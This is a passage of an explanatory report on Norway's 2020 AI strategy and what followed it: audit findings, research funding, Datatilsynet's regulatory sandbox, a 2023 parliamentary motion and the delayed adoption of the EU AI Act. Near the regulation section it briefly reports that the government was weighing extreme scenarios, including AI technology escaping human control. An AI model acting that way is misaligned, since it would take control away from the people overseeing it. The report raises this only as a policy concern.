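The Digitalisation Agency's only task under the strategy was to write guidance on responsible AI. It published a trial version in June 2023, more than three years after the strategy's launch. The auditors found little in it about how to apply the principles.

In 2020 the government promised to evaluate the strategy at intervals. The ministry told the auditors that it had carried out or started most of the measures, but it had not evaluated the strategy systematically. It also had no overview of AI use in central government. The auditors called its efforts "unsatisfactory", the mildest of their three grades of criticism, and insufficient for Norway's ambition of world-class AI infrastructure.

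The ministry's main defence was that each ministry is responsible for AI in its own sector. It saw its own role as coordination and general support, particularly guidance. This is partly reasonable, because a tax office and a hospital need different systems. But the auditors pointed out that many agencies struggle with nearly identical legal questions. The state pension fund had a clear legal basis for processing personal data. The welfare agency Nav, under the same ministry, did not, even though Datatilsynet had raised the problem in January 2022. When such questions are left to each sector, agencies solve them separately or leave them unresolved.

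The auditors had weaker evidence for calling the potential of AI "immense". They cited an estimate by the consultancy Menon that AI could bring the public sector efficiency gains equivalent to 155,000 full-time jobs. Menon had asked the language model GPT-4 how much AI could be used in different jobs and multiplied the answers by employment figures. In October 2025 the auditors added a clearer warning about the estimate's uncertainty. Their findings about data, law and skills do not depend on it. The Storting's scrutiny committee took up the audit in *Innst. 50 S (2024–2025)*.

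### The research billion

The Labour government later set aside NOK 1 billion over five years for AI research, funding that Astrup's strategy had lacked. In its status list, the ministry credited this to the 2020 promise to strengthen basic computing research. The money was to fund four to six research centres, and the application process was under way in September 2024.

In *Hva vil egentlig regjeringen vil bruke KI-milliarden på*, Morten Irgens, a senior adviser at Oslo Metropolitan University (OsloMet), and Christen Krogh, its rector, welcomed new investment but warned that the government might spend the money within the "already failed" strategy of January 2020. They feared that the strategy put too little weight on helping to develop the technology, underestimated the cost and complexity, and lacked a clear focus on AI.

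The strategy can be credited with a resource centre, a broadband act and a working sandbox, so "failed" is too strong, but their objection about focus had some basis. The programme's mandate covered the consequences of AI and digital technology, research on digital technologies themselves, and their use in innovation. In November 2023 the Research Council's expert advisers called this an enormously broad field and narrowed it to AI and closely related technologies, according to Forskningsrådet's *1. notat fra rådgivende ekspertgruppe for KI-satsingen*. They wanted the research to make AI more accurate, explainable and sustainable, and better at indicating how uncertain its answers are.

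Large infrastructure for language models and machine learning was outside the advisers' mandate, but they noted that some of the research would need it to have an effect, which supports the worry about cost. A billion kroner over five years is NOK 200 million a year, about half of what the Research Council was already giving to AI, robotics and big data, according to the 2019 calculation. That is a substantial addition if the ordinary funding continues, but hardly enough on its own to make Norway the central AI nation the advisers hoped it would be by 2030. They said the billion would have a limited effect and would have to attract other money.

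### The 80 per cent target

In spring 2024 Karianne Tung, the Labour minister of digitalisation, set a target for 80 per cent of the public sector to be using AI by 2025. Unlike most of Astrup's measures, this target was measurable. Digi.no's *Digitaliseringsministeren får kritikk for offentlig KI-mål* (2024), citing the broadcaster NRK, reports that Lisa Reutter, who had studied AI in the Norwegian public sector since 2018, called it so unrealistic that she almost had to laugh. Reutter thought the government should identify problems before choosing a solution, and said that funding, skills and political goals were lacking. Astrup's ministry had used a survey she co-wrote in 2019, in which agencies named organisational culture, law and data protection as major obstacles.

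It is hard to tell whether the public sector reached the 80 per cent target, because the ministry had no overview to start from and the answer depends on what counts as using AI. An agency that buys its staff access to a chatbot could qualify almost immediately, while one that wants to train a model on its own case files may need years to settle the legal basis. The target therefore gives agencies a reason to choose the chatbot even where training a model would improve services more.

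Some of the unfinished work from 2020 passed to the government's 2024 digitalisation strategy, *Fremtidens digitale Norge* ("The Digital Norway of the Future"). The promised strategy for digital skills in the public sector, for example, became one of its measures. Tung later launched KI Norge, a national centre for advice on AI, led by the former Nav director Hans Christian Holte. In Teknisk Ukeblad's *Slik blir KI Norge*, Tung said the centre was for organisations that don't know whether they are allowed to use AI, don't know where to begin, or can't afford consultants. The auditors had asked for more practical guidance of this kind.

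### A replacement in 2027

Finland updated its AI strategy in November 2020, three years after publishing the first. Norway kept Astrup's strategy even after ChatGPT arrived. When Torgeir Micaelsen took over as digitalisation minister in 2026, the commentator Haraldsen argued in *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi* (2026) that the new minister's first task had to be writing an entirely new strategy. Haraldsen wanted him to balance Norway's dependence on foreign technology companies against its wish for more national control.

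Three weeks later the government announced a new national AI strategy for the first half of 2027. Micaelsen called the technology very powerful and said it was developing very fast (Jørgenrud, *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt*, 2026). Micaelsen also thought advanced models challenged security and privacy in completely new ways. The following week, *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reported that the government was working on an AI safety strategy, while researchers warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. On 13 November the ministry announced a fast-working expert group on what AI means for Norway's fundamental security interests (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026).

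## What has Astrup said about AI risk and regulation, and what did Norway do?

Astrup's own statements about AI are mostly optimistic, and he has said little about its risks. The clearest examples date from his year as Minister of Digitalisation. The main later document on AI under his name is a motion he and five party colleagues put to the Storting in 2023. The strategy's argument against regulating AI too early is in the ministry's chapters, for which he was responsible as minister, not in the foreword he signed.

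### Astrup's own words

On 7 November 2019, two months before the strategy's launch, Astrup spoke at a seminar at the research institute SINTEF during a state visit by Slovenia's president. In *AI for a better future* (Astrup, 2019), he called AI the one emerging technology that "may revolutionize" public services, industry and cities. He promised that the strategy would also deal with ethics, privacy and security, but gave no example of harm.

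Astrup argued that Norway and Slovenia, as small countries, must work through the EU and the EEA to make European values central to the use of AI. He called the EU expert group's guidelines "a very good basis" for this. He also wanted data to move freely within the EEA, without unjustified "localisation requirements", which are rules that make companies keep data in a particular country. These aims are compatible because countries that follow the same privacy rules have less reason to stop data at the border. Astrup did not call for any new law on AI in the speech, and the only rules he wanted to change were ones he wanted removed.

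In his foreword to the strategy, which the Norwegian Government published in January 2020, Astrup wrote that AI raises "some difficult questions". He asked who is responsible for the consequences of a decision made by AI, what happens when autonomous systems make decisions that people disagree with and that may cause harm, and how to keep the technology from reinforcing discrimination. He offered transparency, explainability and cautious testing as guiding principles.

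Those principles help with some of his questions more than others. Testing can reveal that a system works badly for one group, and an explanation can show where a decision went wrong, but who must pay for the damage is a matter for liability law. Astrup also gave a commercial reason for taking ethics seriously, writing that a lead in trustworthy AI could become a key advantage in global competition. He has compared AI with the internet, which spread around the world long before most of the laws that now govern it were passed.

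### The argument against early regulation

The ministry warned in the strategy that regulating a technology too early can have unintended effects and deprive society of useful innovation. Its example was deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or pictures of people. The technology behind them can also produce synthetic data, which lets researchers train AI without using real people's information, so banning it would also remove a tool for protecting privacy.

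The example is a good argument against banning a technique, but it gives little reason to delay regulation, because lawmakers can regulate how people use the technique. The EU has since done so. Its AI Act has required clear labels on deepfakes since 2 August 2026, according to *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (Estep, 2026). This rule does not restrict a hospital that generates artificial patient records for research, because those records are not deepfakes.

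The EU's own experience gives the ministry better support. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and less than two years later the EU had to postpone some of the Act's most important duties. The amendments of 27 July 2026 give businesses more time to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports that the Norwegian consultation paper on the changes attributes the delay to technical standards, guidance and national supervision taking longer than expected. The EU had written duties before anyone had worked out in detail how companies should fulfil them. But the same amendments also banned more practices, so lawmakers who start early can still correct and extend their work.

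The ministry's argument also leaves out the problems caused by unclear or missing rules. Many organisations in Datatilsynet's regulatory sandbox saw their AI projects as risky because of legal grey areas and a lack of settled case law. A public agency must have a legal basis for processing people's data, so it may need a new law before it can use AI. In such cases, waiting to legislate holds back innovation.

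The ministry's patience in 2020 was easier to defend because it thought artificial general intelligence was "a long way" off. AI models have since gone from performing single narrow tasks to completing software projects that take a skilled person a day or more, and to proving mathematical theorems that had been open for decades. The Norwegian government's view of the risks has also changed. By November 2026 it was taking the most extreme scenarios seriously, from biological weapons to technology that escapes human control, according to Jørgenrud's *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen* (2026). But the old doubt about regulation remains, and the headline of Urke's article on the planned AI safety strategy includes a quotation that it is "difficult to know how much to regulate a technology".

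### Datatilsynet's sandbox

Astrup's government preferred to let organisations try out AI under supervision. Datatilsynet opened its regulatory sandbox in autumn 2020 as a two-year trial, and 2021 was its first year of operation. Six ministries shared the cost. A similar scheme already run by Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, served as a model.

The sandbox is meant to encourage ethical and responsible AI from a privacy perspective. One objective, according to OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox on AI* (2025), is to help businesses better understand data protection requirements. Datatilsynet also expected to learn from the projects and share the lessons with organisations that did not take part.

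Organisations apply when Datatilsynet announces a round, and an admissions committee helps choose the projects. A project must use personal data to develop a product or service and show a benefit to the public. Datatilsynet has tried to pick a mix of projects from the public and private sectors. Participants work through the legal questions with its staff, mostly in joint workshops, and at the end Datatilsynet publishes a report that others can use.

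Datatilsynet's sandbox is an extended guidance service and, unlike some sandboxes, does not grant exemptions from the law. Karianne Tung, then the Labour minister of digitalisation, explained this to the Storting in a letter of 12 January 2024, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Representantforslag om Norges neste steg for kunstig intelligens* (2024). Participating organisations remain responsible for how they treat personal data during and after the project. The arrangement is more modest than the temporary exemptions that the lawyers' association asked the government to consider in 2019.

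#### One project: predicting sick leave

The welfare agency Nav took part in one of the first projects. It wanted to use machine learning to predict which people on sick leave would still need follow-up two months later. Its advisers could then avoid calling employees, employers and sometimes doctors to unnecessary meetings. The final report from NAV (2022) covers the legal basis, fairness and explainability.

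Nav could legally use AI to support an adviser's decision about a meeting, because the law already gave it the task of making that decision. But Nav first had to train the model on the records of many people whose cases were closed, and it was unclear whether the same law, which was written for casework, allowed that.

The sandbox identified the problem before Nav put the system into use. Its guidance could not fix the problem, because only lawmakers can supply a missing legal basis. The national auditors later found that Nav still lacked a clear one.

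#### Did it work?

Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen (2023), in *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens*, judged the sandbox a good measure. The three consultants relied mainly on interviews and project documents. Participants rated the effect as very high, and the consultants thought participants were unlikely to have achieved the same gains elsewhere. A law firm could have done some of the legal assessments but could not have offered critical discussion with the regulator or contact with other projects in the same position.

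The benefits to everyone else were harder to demonstrate. The consultants wanted final reports with enough technical depth for AI developers to use, and a register of questions that recur across projects. They found that Datatilsynet took too long to approve its reports and needed more technical expertise. They also asked it to consider how to follow up when a project reveals a need for new rules, as Nav's did. Staff who normally carry out inspections found it demanding to switch to advising.

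This is fairly good evidence that the sandbox helped those who got in, but weaker evidence that it was worth the money. Datatilsynet commissioned the evaluation, most of the evidence came from people involved in the scheme, and Stenstadvold and colleagues did not examine cost-effectiveness.

By then the government had decided to make the sandbox permanent. From 2023 it also widened the scope from AI to privacy-friendly innovation and digitalisation in general. In autumn 2024 Datatilsynet and Finanstilsynet, the financial regulator, invited banks to propose projects on sharing data to fight economic crime. They accepted all five applications they received (Finanstilsynet, *Fem prosjekter tas inn i den regulatoriske sandkassen for å utforske datadeling*, 2025). The topic was narrow, so the low number does not necessarily mean that interest had fallen.

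The scheme was still running in 2026. The newest projects in Datatilsynet's *Reports from the sandbox projects*, dated 18 February 2026, concern payment fraud and the use of data from BankID, Norway's most common electronic ID. Participants in the payment fraud project also asked whether the rules need to change. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev 2026* (2026) set aside NOK 6 million of Datatilsynet's 2026 budget of NOK 91.6 million for the sandbox.

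### The 2023 motion

Astrup returned to AI policy in late 2023 as an opposition member of Stortinget, when he, Linda Hofstad Helleland and four other Høyre members put forward a motion with 20 proposals. Stortinget's *Innst. 228 S (2023–2024)* contains the proposals and the committee's response. Helleland is listed first, so it is impossible to tell which ideas were Astrup's.

Several proposals concerned growth and skills, such as further education in AI, Nordic language models and joint purchasing by municipalities. Others would have given the state a larger role in controlling AI than the 2020 strategy had done. The six members wanted the government to

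- examine ways of approving AI systems whose errors could have very serious consequences but which could also be especially useful to society,
- set up an independent AI council to follow developments and advise on questions of principle,
- assess how well the EU's AI Act would serve Norwegian interests, and how Norway could adopt it as quickly as possible,
- review which laws are unclear when applied to technology such as AI, with particular attention to transparency, legal safeguards, privacy and consumer rights.

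The last of these resembles an unkept promise in Astrup's strategy to look for regulations that hamper useful AI, but the emphasis had changed from removing obstacles to protecting people.

#### Approving AI like medicine

Astrup was not on the committee that considered the motion, so the detailed reasoning in its report came from others. Members from Høyre, the Socialist Left Party and the Red Party explained the approval idea by comparing AI with medicines. One company may build a general model, a second adapt it, and a third sell the finished product. If the possible damage is great, the later companies may refuse liability and leave all of it with the first. The members feared this would discourage innovation even where the benefit to society justified the risk.

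The committee members suggested a system of testing and approval for the most dangerous uses of AI, similar to the one for medicines, and named self-driving vehicles as a natural place to start. Medicines are thoroughly tested for side effects before they reach the market, and once the authorities have approved them, the producer's liability is limited.

The comparison works best for a product with one defined purpose, like a self-driving car, and less well for a general language model, which people can use for purposes nobody tested. A medicine also stays the same after approval, whereas a developer may update an AI model every few weeks. Somebody would have to decide which updates require a new approval. Limited liability is another problem, because an injured person still needs compensation from someone.

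#### The council and its critics

Høyre's committee members wanted to model the AI council on Norway's Biotechnology Advisory Board, and the party had set aside NOK 10 million for it in its alternative budget for 2024. They thought the council could eventually become a statutory supervisor of algorithms. This went considerably further than the party's government had gone four years earlier, when it left supervision to the existing regulators.

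The Socialist Left and Red members considered the council unnecessary because the Norwegian Board of Technology already did this kind of work. Tung agreed, and added that the media, consumer, equality and data protection bodies gave advice in their own fields. Their objection is convincing against an advisory council but less so against a supervisor, since the Board of Technology has no power to inspect algorithms.

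Other parties wanted different approaches. The Socialist Left had earlier proposed a moratorium on commercial AI tools in the public sector until rules for their use were in place. The Progress Party wanted Norway to regulate AI together with its allies, because the technology crosses borders.

#### "Already taken care of"

The governing Labour and Centre parties did not support any of the proposals, saying the government was already addressing or considering them. This was true of some proposals. In her letter, Tung mentioned a forthcoming plan for taking part in the EU's digital programme, a study of who should supervise AI, and preparations to adopt the AI Act. On approval methods, she referred to the AI Act, which sets requirements for AI in areas such as transport, medical equipment and critical infrastructure.

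But the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance turned down other proposals. Tung did not think a single review of the laws would solve the problem, since most Norwegian law is technology-neutral and applies whether or not someone uses AI. She also doubted the value of an AI council. The motion also asked for a separate sandbox for health technology. The health ministry advised against one that could grant exemptions, because EEA law fully harmonises most of the rules on medicines and medical devices, and Norway could not waive those on its own. It preferred guidance, including joint meetings where developers could question several health authorities at once.

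On 7 March 2024 the committee recommended that the Storting reject the motion. The recommendation was backed by members from Labour, the Centre Party, the Progress Party and the Socialist Left, which together had won 110 of the Storting's 169 seats at the 2021 election. Høyre's members resubmitted 19 of the 20 proposals as minority proposals. They had support from both the Socialist Left and the Red Party for seven of them and from one of the two for another seven. No other party supported the other five, which included the AI council and the assessment of the AI Act. Høyre's members dropped one proposal, a ban on helping foreign intelligence services with influence operations, after the government introduced a bill on the subject.

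### The AI Act in Norway

Tung told the Storting in January 2024 that the government was working for the AI Act to apply in Norway at the same time as in the EU. An official working group had concluded that the act was relevant to the EEA and that Norway should introduce it in parallel. Astrup and his colleagues also wanted this, as fast as possible, but Norway did not introduce the act at the same time as the EU.

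The AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets stricter requirements for those that could do serious harm, for example in policing, recruitment and university admissions. It also covers general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. In 2025 the Norwegian government sent out a draft law to apply these rules in Norway, and just under 150 organisations, companies, public bodies and others responded. In *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*, the government said it expected the law to come into force from late summer 2026.

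It also announced KI-Norge, the national AI centre that Tung launched in June 2026. The centre is part of the Digitalisation Agency and will house a second regulatory sandbox, which the AI Act requires. Datatilsynet, the Digitalisation Agency and the National Communications Authority share responsibility for the sandbox, and Datatilsynet has NOK 3.9 million for its part in 2026. Companies will be able to use the new sandbox to develop, test and validate AI systems under the AI Act's rules, whereas Datatilsynet's older one deals with privacy. The act protects participants from administrative fines if they follow the authorities' guidance in good faith.

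By August 2026 the timetable had slipped. Tung told Estep that the government aimed to present a bill in spring 2027, but that progress depended on negotiations with the EU about adapting the act to the EEA. Europalov had noted in June that the act was not yet part of the EEA Agreement. The EU's amendments caused further work. The final duties had been due to apply by 2 August 2027, according to the Council of the EU's amending text (2026), but the timetable now runs to August 2028. Torgeir Micaelsen, Tung's successor, opened a consultation on the amendments on 30 October 2026. He expected them to simplify the requirements for businesses and give them more opportunities to test new products.

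In March 2024, Høyre's committee members warned that setting standards for so many kinds of high-risk AI would be a major challenge with many unanswered questions, and they wanted Norway to help write the standards. Missing standards later became one of the reasons for the EU's delay.

Tung insisted that the delay did not leave AI unregulated. Norway's privacy, copyright and criminal laws apply to AI as they do to other technology, and a Norwegian company that offers an AI system in the EU must follow the AI Act there. Norway has few or no providers of general-purpose models, so the delay matters less for the part of the act that covers them.

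Since 2 August 2026, companies in Sweden have had a legal duty to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. Astrup's government adopted the same idea in 2020 as part of its transparency principle, but a company that serves only Norwegian customers still has no such duty under an AI law. As of December 2026, the government has not yet put Norway's AI bill before the Storting.
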